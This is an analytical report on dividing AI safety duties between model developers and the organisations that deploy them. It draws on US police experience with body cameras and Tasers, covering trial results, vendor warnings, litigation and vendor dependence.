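# One AI Model, Thousands of Operators: What Police Technology Shows About Dividing Safety Duties Between Developers and Deployers

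## The problem and the police comparison

A frontier AI model is a large general-purpose system, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that one company trains and then offers to others. The organisations that use it differ widely in technical skill, safety practice and how closely anyone oversees them. Whether the model does harm depends partly on its developer and partly on these organisations, and how to divide safety duties between them is unsettled in AI governance. Many organisations already use these models. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, gave figures from Ramp, a corporate-card company, on more than 70,000 US businesses. In July 2026, nearly 44% of them were paying Anthropic and nearly 40% were paying OpenAI. That is roughly 30,000 business customers for each developer among the clients of one card company, whose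 customers are disproportionately technology firms and do not include many large enterprises.

American police agencies have had a similar arrangement for decades. Around 18,000 agencies, most of them small, buy the same devices and software from a few vendors (the best known is Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun) and largely write their own rules for using them. The comparison is imperfect because a language model, unlike a stun gun, has thousands of purposes, so its developer can foresee far less about how customers will use it. But police equipment has been in use long enough for researchers, courts and auditors to see the results of this arrangement.

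### Who knows what along the chain

The developer is the company that trains a model and offers it to others. A vendor sells a finished product, which it may build on another company's model. The operator (laws often say "deployer") is the organisation that uses the product in its own work, and the user is the individual who works with it. With software that drafts police reports, for instance, a developer trains the language model, a vendor builds it into a product for police, a department buys the product, and an officer signs the resulting report. The person the report describes has no say in any of these steps.

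Each party controls something different. The developer decides how to train the model, which requests it should refuse and who gets access. The vendor writes the model's instructions, designs the screens and chooses which protections customers can switch off. The operator decides which staff may use the product and for which tasks, what training they need first and what checks apply. The user decides whether to accept a particular output.

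Knowledge is just as scattered among developers, vendors and operators. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observed in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how others will use them. Vendors adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Operators understand their own use best, so they know what the consequences of a failure would be, but they may not know about weaknesses that the developer or vendor has already found. Laws can require developers to pass on warnings, but warnings only help with known risks. Reed and colleagues point out that commercial secrecy keeps some risks hidden. Other risks are still unnoticed, and some arise only after the operator has started using the system, when components from different companies interact.

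Testing could in principle reveal such faults, but few operators can do it well. It requires staff who know how to test a model, a large set of realistic cases, and enough access to see what changed when the developer or vendor updates the product, and a police department with eight officers has none of these.

Reed and colleagues borrow a principle from the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that it makes sense to hold a party accountable only if it both knows about the risk and can control it. In an AI supply chain, the knowledge and the control often belong to different companies. Reed and colleagues conclude that regulators should keep the regulated operator primarily responsible but should not place the whole burden on any one party. Their paper is a legal analysis of British and EU rules, written with financial support from Microsoft, a large seller of AI services. It identifies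 who has the knowledge but does not measure how much harm results.

### A country of small agencies

The United States had 17,541 state and local law enforcement agencies in June 2018, according to *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (Gardner and Scott, 2022). About 40% of them had fewer than ten officers, counting two part-timers as one full-timer, compared with 53% in 1996. The 80 agencies with 1,000 or more officers made up 0.5% of the total and employed 29% of all full-time officers.

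Newer figures cover a narrower group but show the same pattern. The Bureau of Justice Statistics (2026) reported that 7% of general-purpose agencies (local police, sheriffs and state police) had at least 100 officers in 2020, and that these agencies employed 66% of all officers. Drug Policy Facts' *Law Enforcement Personnel in the US*, which draws on the Bureau's data, reports that 46% of local police departments had fewer than ten officers that year. A safeguard that only large agencies adopt can therefore cover most officers and still miss most agencies.

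Police agencies rarely buy technology systematically. In *Research on the Impact of Technology on Policing Strategy*, Strom (2016) analysed responses from 749 agencies to a 2014 national survey. Of these agencies, 96% had at least one of 18 core technologies. Agencies with 250 or more officers used an average of 18 of the 38 technologies on the full list, compared with about 10 for agencies overall. Nationally, Strom found little connection between an agency's policing strategy and the technology it acquired, though the connection was stronger in large agencies. Haskins and Chapman (2018), summarising the same research in *Harmonizing Police Technology Acquisitions with Policing Strategy*, attribute purchases instead to executives' decisions, perceived needs, community demands and available funding.

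Vendors let police try some products for free, and many agencies have received government grants to acquire and test new technology, according to ICJIA, the Illinois state agency for criminal justice research. But buyers often lack the evidence they need. Matthew Barter and Ian Adams, in Police Chief Magazine's *Technology, Trust, and Taxpayer Dollars* (2026), warn that many vendor claims would not survive minimal scrutiny, and that where good studies exist, a tool's effects often depend on the setting and how the agency implemented it. Their example is gunshot detection, a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire. Existing research suggests it is unlikely to reduce gun homicides much by itself, but it may help officers arrive sooner and recover evidence.

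No national body sets the rules for how all these agencies use what they buy. They answer to cities, counties and states, and legislatures at every level have mostly declined to regulate them. Friedman and Ponomarenko (2015), in *Democratic Policing*, call policing agencies the least regulated part of executive government, even though no other part threatens people's liberties more. Crump (2016) describes how federal national security policies also affect routine policing, in communities whose police departments vary greatly in competence and trustworthiness. This federal influence spreads equipment but not rules for using it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some cities and counties require their police to seek approval before deploying surveillance technology, but these ordinances don't cover neighboring jurisdictions.

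### Variance, dependence and standards

Three questions about police technology also apply to AI. One concerns implementation variance, the differences in results that come from how operators use a product rather than from the product itself. Strom readily saw this on site visits, where two agencies could own the same technology but differ widely in how, and how well, they used it.

*Realizing the Potential of Technology in Policing* (Koper, Lum and colleagues, 2015) examined four police agencies, each with more than 1,000 officers, through interviews, field observation and a survey that about 1,700 officers answered. One agency had recently installed a new records system. It had technical faults, and officers found it cumbersome and had to learn new offence codes at the same time. Two to three years later, 62% of the agency's patrol officers still said that information technology had not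 made them more productive. In another agency, with older and more refined systems, the figure was 14%.

That gap doesn't reflect differences in implementation alone, because the two agencies ran different systems. But it does show that a badly handled introduction can still affect an agency years later. It also shows that large agencies aren't necessarily competent at introducing technology, since all four agencies were among the largest in the country. Koper and colleagues advise caution in applying their results to small agencies.

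Lum, Koper and Willis (2016), in *Understanding the Limits of Technology's Impact on Police Effectiveness*, used two of the same case studies to explain why results diverge. They attribute the divergence to "technological frames", the assumptions and habits through which people in an organisation understand a tool. Officers who see their job as answering calls and making arrests will use a crime database to look up suspects but seldom to plan prevention, whatever its designers intended. They also cite a national study by Luis Garicano and Paul Heaton, which found no direct link between police information technology and crime or clearance rates. A link appeared only where agencies had also changed how they managed their work.

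Vendor dependence is an operator's reliance on its supplier for data, training, rules or evidence. It raises the separate question of whether the operator can still challenge the supplier or leave. Rogers (2024), a former manager of police support services, writes in *Technology in Smaller Law Enforcement Agencies* that small agencies often need vendors or consultants to install equipment and run programmes, and that a dispatcher or patrol officer may be in charge of a whole system. Contracts can increase this dependence. Barter and Adams describe a shift since the mid-2010s from one-time purchases to subscriptions, which commonly run for several years, renew automatically and contain built-in price increases. A contract may also let the vendor decide where police data are stored, who can see them and whether the department may disclose them.

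The remaining question is about standards, and buyers easily overlook the difference between two kinds. A product standard is a test that a device or model must pass before sale, while an operating standard governs how people must use, maintain and check it afterwards. Protections inside the product can also be either optional safeguards, which the vendor offers and each operator may switch on or off, or a mandatory minimum, which the developer, the vendor or the law imposes on everyone.

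### An invented example

The following numbers are made up, but they help to show why these distinctions matter. Suppose that operators use a model 1,000,000 times and that it makes an error in 1% of uses, which gives 10,000 errors. Strong operators account for 80% of the uses and catch 95% of the errors before they do harm. Weak operators account for 20% and catch 40%. For each group, the number of missed errors is

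uses × error rate × (1 − catch rate).

Strong operators miss 400 errors and weak ones miss 1,200. Weak operators account for a fifth of the uses but three quarters of the missed errors, so a person affected by a weak operator's work is twelve times as likely to suffer a missed error as a person affected by a strong operator's. The table shows the effect of improving one part of the system.

| Change | Missed by strong operators | Missed by weak operators | Total |
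|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Developer halves the error rate | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Mandatory minimum lifts weak operators to 80% | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Strong operators improve to 99% | 80 | 1,200 | 1,280 |
| Developer halves the error rate, but catch rates fall to 90% and 20% | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |

A better model and a mandatory minimum reduce missed errors by the same amount here, and together they would bring the total down to 400. Better practice among operators who are already careful achieves much less. This is a problem for voluntary programmes, because careful operators are the most likely to join them. The result depends on the share of uses that weak operators handle. If they handled only 5%, the total would start at 775. The minimum would then remove about a quarter of the missed errors, while halving the error rate would still remove half.

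The last row is calculated without the assumption, used in the other rows, that people check just as carefully when errors become rare. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that human reviewers will at some point stop exercising judgment and rubber-stamp what an AI system suggests. If that happens to the extent shown in the table, half of the benefit of the better model disappears, and the strong operators miss 400 errors, as many as before. How far vigilance actually falls has to be measured, and it probably varies with the task. The problem is also different when an AI agent acts without waiting for approval, because nobody can catch the error beforehand.

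This sum doesn't account for deliberate misuse. An officer who searches a database for a former partner's address may get an accurate answer, and neither a lower error rate nor more careful reading of the outputs would prevent the harm. Preventing it takes limits on access, records of who searched for what, and someone outside the user's circle to review those records.

### Who should take care

The sum shows what each change would achieve but not who should pay for it. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge, argued that liability for accidents should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that he wanted to minimise the combined cost of accidents, of preventing them, of spreading the losses and of running the legal system. If a developer can halve the error rate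 for less than thousands of weak operators would spend on better checking, the duty should fall on the developer. If a compulsory confirmation step in the product would achieve as much for a fraction of the price, the duty should fall on the vendor.

Often no single party can do the job alone. The economist Steven Shavell analysed accidents in which both sides must take care, as drivers and pedestrians must. If one side spends x on precautions and the other spends y, and the probability p of an accident with harm h depends on both, the aim is to minimise

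x + y + p(x, y)h.

If one side must pay for all harm regardless of what the other does, the other has little financial reason to be careful. Full liability for AI developers would tempt operators to skimp on checking, while full liability for operators would give developers less reason to fix flaws that no operator can see. Shavell's analysis also separates how carefully someone acts from how much they do. An operator who follows every rule on checking may still use the model for far too many things.

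Courts could try to identify the cheapest cost avoider after each accident, but the parties may then take too little care beforehand. *Least-Cost Avoidance*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, considers cases in which either of two parties could prevent an accident and neither knows what precautions would cost the other. Neither can predict whom the court will hold liable, and care by either one lowers the risk of liability for both, so each does too little. Developers and operators are plausibly in that position, since a developer does not know what careful review costs a small police department, and the department does not know what another round of safety training would cost the developer. Assigning specific duties in advance would remove some of this uncertainty, provided that whoever assigns them has a fair idea of what each party can do.

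## Body cameras: the same device with different results

A body camera is a small video and audio recorder that a police officer wears on the uniform or on a pair of glasses. Models differ but do much the same job, so large differences in results probably come from something other than the device. Researchers have tested cameras unusually often, but police departments did not wait for the results before adopting them. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47% of general-purpose US agencies had adopted cameras to some extent by 2016, as had 80% of those with at least 500 full-time officers.

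Supporters expected cameras to reduce violence because people tend to behave better when they know someone may be watching. This can work only if the officer wears the camera and switches it on in time, and if the people involved know it is recording. Most of this depends on the department and the officer.

### Rialto and Washington

The first randomised trial took place in Rialto, a Californian city with 54 frontline officers. *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) describes how 988 patrol shifts were randomly assigned over 12 months from February 2012. Officers wore cameras on 489 shifts and not on the other 499. On camera shifts, they had to tell people they were being recorded and record every encounter except those involving informants or sexual assaults on minors.

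Officers used force 8 times on camera shifts and 17 times on shifts without cameras, a difference of about half. Because there were only 25 incidents, the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, runs from slightly less force without cameras to almost five times as much. However, the difference in force per 1,000 contacts with the public was statistically significant.

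Complaints fell more, from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it, but this was a before-and-after comparison. Within the trial, two complaints arose from camera shifts and one from the others, too few to show much about the cameras' effect. Use-of-force incidents also fell across the whole department, from 67 to 25. Ariel and colleagues suspect that officers carried their camera-shift habits into shifts without cameras, though another change in Rialto that year could have had the same effect. Taser, now called Axon, supplied the cameras, and Rialto's police chief was one of the paper's three authors.

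Washington, DC, ran a much larger trial. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without, then compared police records for about seven months after each district received its cameras. They estimated that cameras led to 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year. The standard error was 87, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 97 fewer to 245 more. They also found no clear effect on complaints, arrests for disorderly conduct or court outcomes.

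Washington's strict rule required officers to start recording as soon as they received a call or began an action of their own, and they seem to have followed it. Officers with cameras each uploaded about 665 videos a year, and on 98% of days in 2016 they averaged at least one video per call. These counts don't measure when in an encounter officers started recording, but widespread failure to record is unlikely to explain the result.

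### Ten trials with an average of zero

Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers*, combined ten trials in eight police forces, with 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. Each trial followed the Rialto design. Every week the researchers randomly assigned shifts to run with or without cameras, and officers on camera shifts were supposed to record every encounter and announce the recording.

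On average, cameras made no difference to the use of force, but the results varied more between sites than chance would readily explain. Force fell at three sites, while the results at the other seven pointed toward an increase. Recorded assaults on officers were 15% higher on camera shifts, but this result depended heavily on the two smallest trials.

In *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (2016), the same team looked for the reason. Some police forces had told the researchers that officers were deciding for themselves when to record. The researchers also checked logs and camera data for protocol breaches, such as footage from a shift that should have had no cameras, or a camera shift with no footage. They then sorted the sites into three groups and calculated the cameras' effect on police use of force in each.

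| How officers used cameras | Sites | Officers | Force incidents, camera shifts | Force incidents, other shifts | Published change in force rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Followed the recording rules | 3 | 160 | 76 | 140 | 37% lower |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts, left cameras behind on others | 3 | 315 | 123 | 72 | 71% higher |
| Chose for themselves on all shifts | 4 | 1,647 | 586 | 549 | No clear change |

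The published percentages take the number of arrests into account, so they can't be calculated directly from the raw counts. The average effect is zero because the large fall and the large rise roughly cancel each other out, and the four sites with no clear change contain most of the officers.

The split is weaker evidence than the trials themselves. The trials assigned cameras to shifts at random, so shifts with and without cameras at each site should be otherwise alike. But whether officers followed the rules depended on their police force. A force that can get officers to record every encounter may also train and supervise them better, which may be why cameras work better there.

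Ariel and colleagues say they planned to split the sites by compliance, and they had criteria for a breach of protocol. But they could apply these only after seeing what officers did, and by then they had identified the three sites where use of force fell. They classed the same three as following the protocol. If the sorting had nothing to do with the results, the chance of picking those three from ten would be 1 in 120, so luck alone is a poor explanation. Knowing the results could still have influenced borderline decisions, and the evidence for compliance was not the same everywhere. The compliant group is also small. Two of its three sites had only 45 officers between them and reported identical populations, so they were probably two areas of one police force.

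It is also unclear why selective recording would increase force. One suggestion is that officers switch cameras on when an encounter is already turning violent. This would link recording with force, but it wouldn't explain why there was more force on camera shifts overall, since the researchers counted incidents whether or not anyone recorded them. The other suggestion is that switching on a camera in the middle of an argument provokes people. This would explain the overall increase, but it is still speculation.

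### How far the rules differ

*Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) provides the fullest comparison of rules. It reviews 30 controlled studies completed by September 2019 and was written for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. In 25 of the studies, official policy required officers to record from the start of the shift or at least during most official duties, though the policies differed in how many exceptions they allowed. Officers had little or no choice about recording in 14 studies and some choice in three. In nine, the decision was largely theirs, and in the other four the reviewers could not tell. Officers had to tell people about the camera in 16 studies and did not have to in three, while the requirement was not specified in the rest.

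These figures describe only the agencies that researchers studied. Nationally, 86% of agencies with cameras had a written policy or were preparing one in 2016, which leaves about one in seven with neither. Cameras can also start recording automatically, but this safeguard is optional because the agency or its overseers choose whether and when it applies.

Departments also decide who may see footage and whether supervisors routinely watch it. Both choices should matter if cameras work by making officers expect scrutiny, but Lum and colleagues did not compare results by either one. They also note that researchers have not addressed whether cameras make police more accountable.

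Across the 26 studies that measured force, its use fell by an average of 6.8%, which could easily be due to chance. Complaints fell by 16.6%, with a confidence interval that only just excludes zero. Officers may have behaved better, or people may have been less willing to complain once they knew a recording existed. The effects on force varied widely, and the review's estimate of the spread implies that at most departments the true effect lies between a halving of force and an increase of about 70%.

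| Studies that measured force | Number | Average change in force | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Little or no choice about recording | 12 | −15.8% | −30.7% to +2.3% |
| Some choice | 2 | −59.2% | −84.2% to +5.7% |
| Wide choice | 8 | +22.1% | −4.0% to +55.4% |
| Officers mostly followed the study's instructions | 5 | −29.2% | −46.4% to −6.5% |
| Officers often did not | 10 | +20.1% | −1.4% to +46.2% |
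| Compliance unclear | 11 | −17.1% | −32.8% to +2.2% |

The first three rows concern the rules and the last three concern what officers did. Results improved as rules became stricter, and this trend was statistically significant, although no single level of strictness had a clear effect on force. The pattern for compliance is stronger, as force clearly fell where officers mostly did as the researchers had asked. This suggests that a written rule is of limited use unless the department enforces it. The table partly repeats the earlier finding because its 26 studies include the ten multi-site trials.

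Newer evidence has not settled the matter. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, a US Justice Department listing of evaluated programmes, includes an Australian randomised trial that it rates as having negative effects on both force and complaints. Jefferys and colleagues reviewed 18 American studies of police reforms, ten of them about cameras. Across all the reforms, they found an 11% reduction in force that was not statistically significant. They could not fully explain why the same policy had different effects in different places, because researchers rarely check how well departments carry out a reform.

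They found that force and complaints fell by 31% in two studies where officers or departments had volunteered, but found no clear reduction in ten where participation was mandatory. The difference between these groups was not statistically significant, and two studies are very few. Still, the result should worry anyone who plans to impose a rule on reluctant operators, because a safeguard tested on willing participants may look more effective than it would be elsewhere.

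### Other explanations for the spread

Departments where officers use a lot of force have more room to improve, but neither of two tests clearly shows that cameras help them more. Lum and colleagues tested a version of this idea by comparing five studies of agencies that had recently gone through a scandal, an official review or a federal reform programme with studies of other agencies. Force fell by 13.1% in the first group and 5.9% in the second, a difference well within the range of chance. Complaints fell by 38% and 10%, a wider gap but still inconclusive. In Washington, Yokum and colleagues found small, statistically insignificant effects in all seven police districts, which had very different starting levels of force under the same department and rules.

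Scandals and federal intervention put pressure on police leaders, so the comparison of the five agencies also provides some evidence about local politics. That evidence is crude because many studies did not describe the local background. If early adopters had mostly bought cameras in response to a crisis, results might also depend on the year of adoption, but the reviewers found no clear relationship. Nobody has directly measured how much political pressure changes the effects of cameras.

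Contamination is a more serious problem. It occurs when cameras influence officers in the comparison group, either because colleagues with cameras attend the same incidents or because they wear cameras themselves on other days. It probably affected 24 of the 30 studies in the Campbell review. According to an Oregon Knowledge Bank summary of another paper on the multi-site trials, cameras affected complaints on shifts both with and without them. In Washington, officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together. Yokum and colleagues looked for signs that cameras had changed the behaviour of both groups, but saw no difference in force or complaints before and after the cameras were introduced.

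Contamination usually makes the two groups look more alike, so it could hide a benefit. It can't easily explain why force fell by 37% at some sites and rose by 71% at others when all of them used the same design.

Nearly all the figures on force come from officers' own reports, which are another possible source of error. An officer who knows that a video exists may report a minor shove that would otherwise go unmentioned, so force could appear to rise when only the reporting had changed. But this would explain the whole spread only if cameras affected reporting very differently from one department to another.

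### How much the rules explain

A rough calculation from the multi-site figures suggests that differences between the three groups of sites account for about 86% of the variation in results across the ten trials. It uses a standard measure of spread, which adds up each site's squared distance from the average and gives more weight to more precise results. The total is 17.9, with about 15.4 of it between the groups, and the variation within the groups is no more than chance would produce. The 86% overstates the effect of recording practice, because it also includes some luck and everything else that distinguished the compliant police forces from the others.

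Outside those ten trials, the share is probably lower. When Lum and colleagues excluded those trials, the remaining 16 results on force still varied far more than chance would explain, and none of the factors they tested was enough to explain the variation in the full set. Washington's results also show that a strict rule and high compliance do not guarantee a reduction in force. Recording rules, and how well departments enforce them, plausibly explain a substantial part of the differences in force, but the evidence is too weak to give a reliable percentage. None of the 30 studies tested the rules directly, which would require giving every officer a camera and randomly assigning the recording rule.

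## Stun guns: a manufacturer that writes the training and the warnings

Police departments and their overseers mostly write the recording rules for body cameras, but the manufacturer has played a much larger part with stun guns. A Taser fires two barbed darts on thin wires. If both hit far enough apart, the current between them locks the person's muscles, usually for five seconds per trigger pull. TASER International, which renamed itself Axon in 2017, supplies the weapon, the training course and the safety warnings, and its medical director ran some of the studies behind its claims.

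About 90% of American police forces use Tasers, according to Reuters' *As Taser warns of more risks, cities bear a burden in court*. Federal consumer and workplace safety agencies do not regulate the manufacturer's warnings, because Tasers sold to police count as neither consumer nor workplace products.

The company also controls how departments teach its course. Axon (2019) requires instructors to use all of its materials, so a department can add its own lessons but can't drop the company's. Instructors must also hold a current certification for the model they teach, and students must confirm that they read and understood the warnings before any hands-on drill. Axon's *Taser X2 User Course* (2019) states that the company's training does not set policy on the use of force, which leaves that job to each department.

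### How the warnings grew

Reuters traced how the company's advice to police changed over a decade.

| Year | Advice |
|---|---|
| 2004 | Stun people as many times "as necessary" to gain control. Early training materials also advised aiming at the centre of the chest. |
| 2005 | Avoid prolonged or continuous shocks. |
| 2009 | Aim at the back or, from the front, near the beltline. Risks to the heart are "remote". |
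| 2010 | In rare cases, a shock could affect the heart. |
| 2013 | In rare cases, a shock could take over the heartbeat and lead to cardiac arrest. Avoid more than 15 seconds in total, and avoid shocking people who may be drugged, agitated, exhausted, asthmatic, elderly, frail or running. |

Research and lawsuits pushed the company in this direction. Animal studies published in 2006 found that a shock to the chest could disrupt the heartbeat. In June 2008 the company lost a wrongful death trial for the first time. Police in Salinas, California, had shocked a man 25 times in 74 seconds. The jury awarded his family $6.2 million, but the company got the award reduced to $150,000 on appeal.

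TASER International gave two different explanations for changing its advice on where to aim in 2009. *New Medical Research Disproves the Acidosis Theory of Liability*, a training bulletin, advised officers to avoid the chest partly because of a remote risk to the heart. *TASER Training Bulletin 15.0 Regarding Medical Research Update and Revised Warnings* (2009), a memo answering customers' questions, said that the change had "less to do with safety" than with managing legal risk, and that officers could still fire at the chest. A Canadian inquiry had recently reported on a man who died after police stunned him five times. Rick Smith, the company's chief executive, told Police Magazine that without the new advice, plaintiffs would have accused the company and the police of ignoring the inquiry.

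An officer who wanted to know whether chest shots were dangerous could find support for either answer. Matt Masters, a Kansas City officer who had carried a Taser since 2002, told Reuters that he didn't learn until 2014 that the advice had changed. That year his 17-year-old son went into cardiac arrest after an officer stunned him in the chest for at least 20 seconds. The company denies that the Taser caused the cardiac arrest.

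### Who pays when someone dies

Reuters (2017) searched court records, police reports and news stories and found 1,005 deaths in the United States that followed police use of a Taser from 1983 to July 2017. It left out nearly all cases in which police also shot the person. Reporters obtained official cause-of-death rulings for 712 of the deaths. In 153 of these, the coroner or medical examiner listed the Taser as a cause or contributing factor, often alongside drugs, heart disease or other kinds of force.

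The 1,005 is therefore not a count of deaths that Tasers caused. TASER International attributed only 24 deaths to its weapons, all from secondary injuries such as falls or fires. Serious harm is also rare relative to use. In its 2009 memo, the company cited a field study that put the risk of serious injury at 0.25%.

Families filed at least 442 wrongful death suits. Of these, 435 named police or local governments as defendants, and 128 named the company. Local governments lost or settled 232 of the 366 cases against them that had concluded. In the 193 cases where Reuters could establish the payouts, cities and their insurers paid $172 million. Some of that money was for harm from other force, such as punches or baton strikes, which families also alleged in nearly three quarters of the suits. The company would not disclose what it had paid.

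A longer list of warnings can shift legal responsibility from the manufacturer to the police department. A manufacturer must warn buyers of foreseeable dangers. If it has not, a dead person's family can argue that the police did not know the risk because the company never told them. Once the company has issued a warning, it can blame the department for ignoring it, and the law's treatment of expert buyers may strengthen that defence. A longer list also makes it more likely that any given death involved a situation the company had warned about. Reuters later calculated that the groups the company describes as at higher risk make up nearly a third of the US population.

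Court records fit this account. From 2004 to 2009, more than 40% of the wrongful death suits against local governments also named the company. After the 2009 warning, the share fell to about 20%. La-Reko Williams died in 2011 after an officer in Charlotte, North Carolina, shot him in the chest with a Taser. His family dropped the company from their suit because of the 2009 warning. The officer testified that he didn't believe his department had ever told him to avoid the chest. The city lost at trial and paid $706,479.

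Smith had promised that the company would help defend officers over chest shots. But in a Phoenix case, its lawyer gave the family suing the city an affidavit with a 10,914-page attachment listing the training communications the company had sent to the city's police. The family then dropped the company from the suit.

The company replied that its warnings protect police as well as itself, and that it cannot decide when officers use the weapon. Suits against local governments fell from at least 44 in 2009 to at least 31 in 2016. But if safer use were the only reason, the company's share of the suits should have stayed about the same.

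Some of the warnings give officers useful instructions, such as to aim lower and stop sooner. Others concern conditions officers can't see, and the company acknowledged in its 2009 bulletin that an officer can't diagnose heart disease or an unknown mixture of drugs. An officer in South Boston, Virginia, testified that if she followed every warning, she would never use her Taser. Ed Davis, a former police chief in Boston, Massachusetts, said the restrictions had helped persuade him not to issue Tasers.

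### How often the weapon works

Departments also relied on the company for information about how well Tasers worked. Over the years, its claims about how often Tasers subdued people in the field ranged from 80% to 97%. Gilbert, Caputo and Hing (2019), in *Tasers are less reliable than their maker has claimed*, an APM Reports investigation, compared these claims with police records. They asked departments in the 20 largest US cities for data and received usable figures from 12, covering more than 30,000 uses. Officers' success rates ranged from 55% in Indianapolis to just under 80% in El Paso, and seven departments were below 70%.

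Departments count differently, so these rates can't be used to rank them. If an officer pulled the trigger three times and only the third shock worked, Los Angeles would record a success rate of 33% and New York 100%. Even with its more generous method, New York reported only 77%. Axon objected that the records may leave out people who surrendered at the sight of a Taser. Those surrenders are a real benefit, but they don't show how often the darts work.

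Comparing models within the same city avoids most of this problem. Axon's X2 and X26P, released in 2011 and 2013, had about half the electrical charge of the older X26, a change the company said would make them safer. Across nearly 14,900 uses in New York, Los Angeles and Houston, officers rated the newer models 6 to 7 percentage points less effective. The gap remained after the reporters accounted for factors such as the type of offence and the officer's rank. Differences in who carried the weapons could still explain part of it, since in 2015 Los Angeles ordered almost every patrol officer to carry an X26P.

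Axon maintained that the newer models worked just as well. The only publicly available study supporting this involved four volunteers, who received two shocks each, although Axon's medical director cited further studies with 150 people in total. Officers also complained that the company's weapons were now too weak. Gilbert (2019), in *Taser maker settles lawsuit with cop who claimed the weapon was underpowered*, reported that Axon paid a former Houston officer $25,000, a sum that lawyers on both sides considered trivial.

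A stun gun's effect depends on distance as well as power. The darts should land at least 12 inches apart, and the X2's darts had to travel about 9 feet to spread that far. In New York and Fort Worth, about 75% of shots came from 7 feet or less. The company's 222-slide course for the X2 gave a preferred range of 7 to 15 feet and mentioned that closer shots affect less muscle, but it did not include an explicit instruction not to fire from closer. In 2018 Axon released the Taser 7, which has darts that spread faster and is designed to work from about 4 feet.

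Gilbert and colleagues found 258 fatal police shootings from 2015 to 2017 in which a Taser had first failed to subdue the person. One was in Burlington, Vermont, where police tried to end a standoff with Phil Grenon, a mentally ill 76-year-old who was standing in his shower with two knives, by firing a Taser X2 at him from 3 or 4 feet away. Grenon pulled out a dart and came at them, and an officer shot and killed him. The police chief learned only afterwards that the department's new Tasers were less powerful than its old ones and failed more often than he had expected.

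He could hardly have detected an unreliable weapon from Burlington's own records. Only seven of the city's roughly 100 officers fired a Taser that year, three of them at Grenon. A weapon that fails 40% of the time still has about a one in six chance of working at least six times in seven uses. Los Angeles had enough data, and its published figures showed a decline in March 2016. It changed its cartridges and later its policies, but Gilbert and colleagues found no evidence that it had investigated why officers rated the new model lower. That June it agreed to buy 4,400 more Tasers.

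### Guidelines that departments could ignore

Departments had another source of advice in the *Electronic Control Weapon Guidelines* (2011), which the Police Executive Research Forum, a national organisation of police leaders, produced with the US Justice Department. It contains 53 recommendations, including that officers should give one five-second shock and then reassess, avoid shocking anyone for more than 15 seconds in total, and never intentionally use two Tasers on a person at once. They should not shock people who resist only passively, and should generally not use the weapon on pregnant women, young children, or elderly or visibly frail people. Everyone who receives a shock should get a medical evaluation, and supervisors should review every use. Departments should also check a random sample of the weapons' stored data against officers' reports.

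The forum advised departments not to rely solely on the manufacturer for training or policy. Its 2010 survey went to 346 agencies, and 194 answered. The outside sources they most often consulted when writing their rules were the manufacturer and professional police organisations. Required training ranged from 2 to 40 hours, and most agencies set no limit on the number of shocks.

The guidelines were voluntary, and the evidence on how many departments followed them is patchy. *An Analysis of Written Conductive Energy Device Policies* (Thomas, Collins and Lovrich, 2012) compared 124 city departments' policies with the forum's earlier 2005 model and concluded that departments had done a "rather poor job" of meeting it. Gerhardstein & Branch (2012), a law firm that represents people suing the police, reviewed policies in one Ohio county. It found two agencies that used Tasers without a policy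 on them and a third that used them although its own policy prohibited them.

The best evidence on how officers use Tasers in practice comes from deaths. *In Hundreds of Deadly Police Encounters, Officers Broke Multiple Safety Guidelines* (Seewer, Dunklin and Stevens, 2024) examined 1,036 deaths from 2012 to 2021 after police used force other than guns. Officers used Tasers in 538 of these cases, and in at least 180 they exceeded the guideline limits of three shocks or 15 seconds in total. The investigation covered only deaths, so we can't tell from it how often officers exceed the limits in other encounters, and the guidelines allow exceptions in emergencies. But some departments had never adopted the limits. In Colorado Springs, for example, policy let officers keep shocking someone until the person's behaviour changed.

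The company could have built part of this limit into the weapon. The forum noted that early versions of the M26, an older Taser, stopped after five seconds, while later versions and the X26 kept going as long as the officer held the trigger. An automatic stop would work in every department that bought the weapon, whatever the department's policy or training. However, an officer could still pull the trigger again, and the stop could be dangerous during an attack.

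### The cost of leaving Axon

Departments now depend on Axon for much more than stun guns. In 2018 Tasers accounted for $253 million of the company's $420 million in sales, but its sales of body cameras and data storage had grown 29-fold since 2012. Police normally upload footage from Axon cameras to its online service, Evidence.com. They may need that footage for years, until trials and appeals are over. A department that changes supplier must therefore keep paying for the old archive or move it without losing the record of who handled each file. It must also train officers on new equipment and connect the new system to its other records.

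Axon also sells Tasers, cameras and storage together in contracts that commonly run for five years. Suppose, with invented prices, that a department would pay $1,200 per officer per year for cameras and storage and $600 for Tasers if it bought them separately, or $1,500 for the bundle. A rival offers cameras and storage for $1,000. Switching would still raise the total to $1,600, because the department would then pay the full $600 for Tasers. The bundle saves the department money today but makes it harder for a cheaper camera company to compete.

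Departments can also miss their chance to end a contract. Barter and Adams recommend in Police Chief Magazine that police keep a list of renewal dates and notice periods, with alerts months ahead, because contracts can renew automatically in the middle of a budget year.

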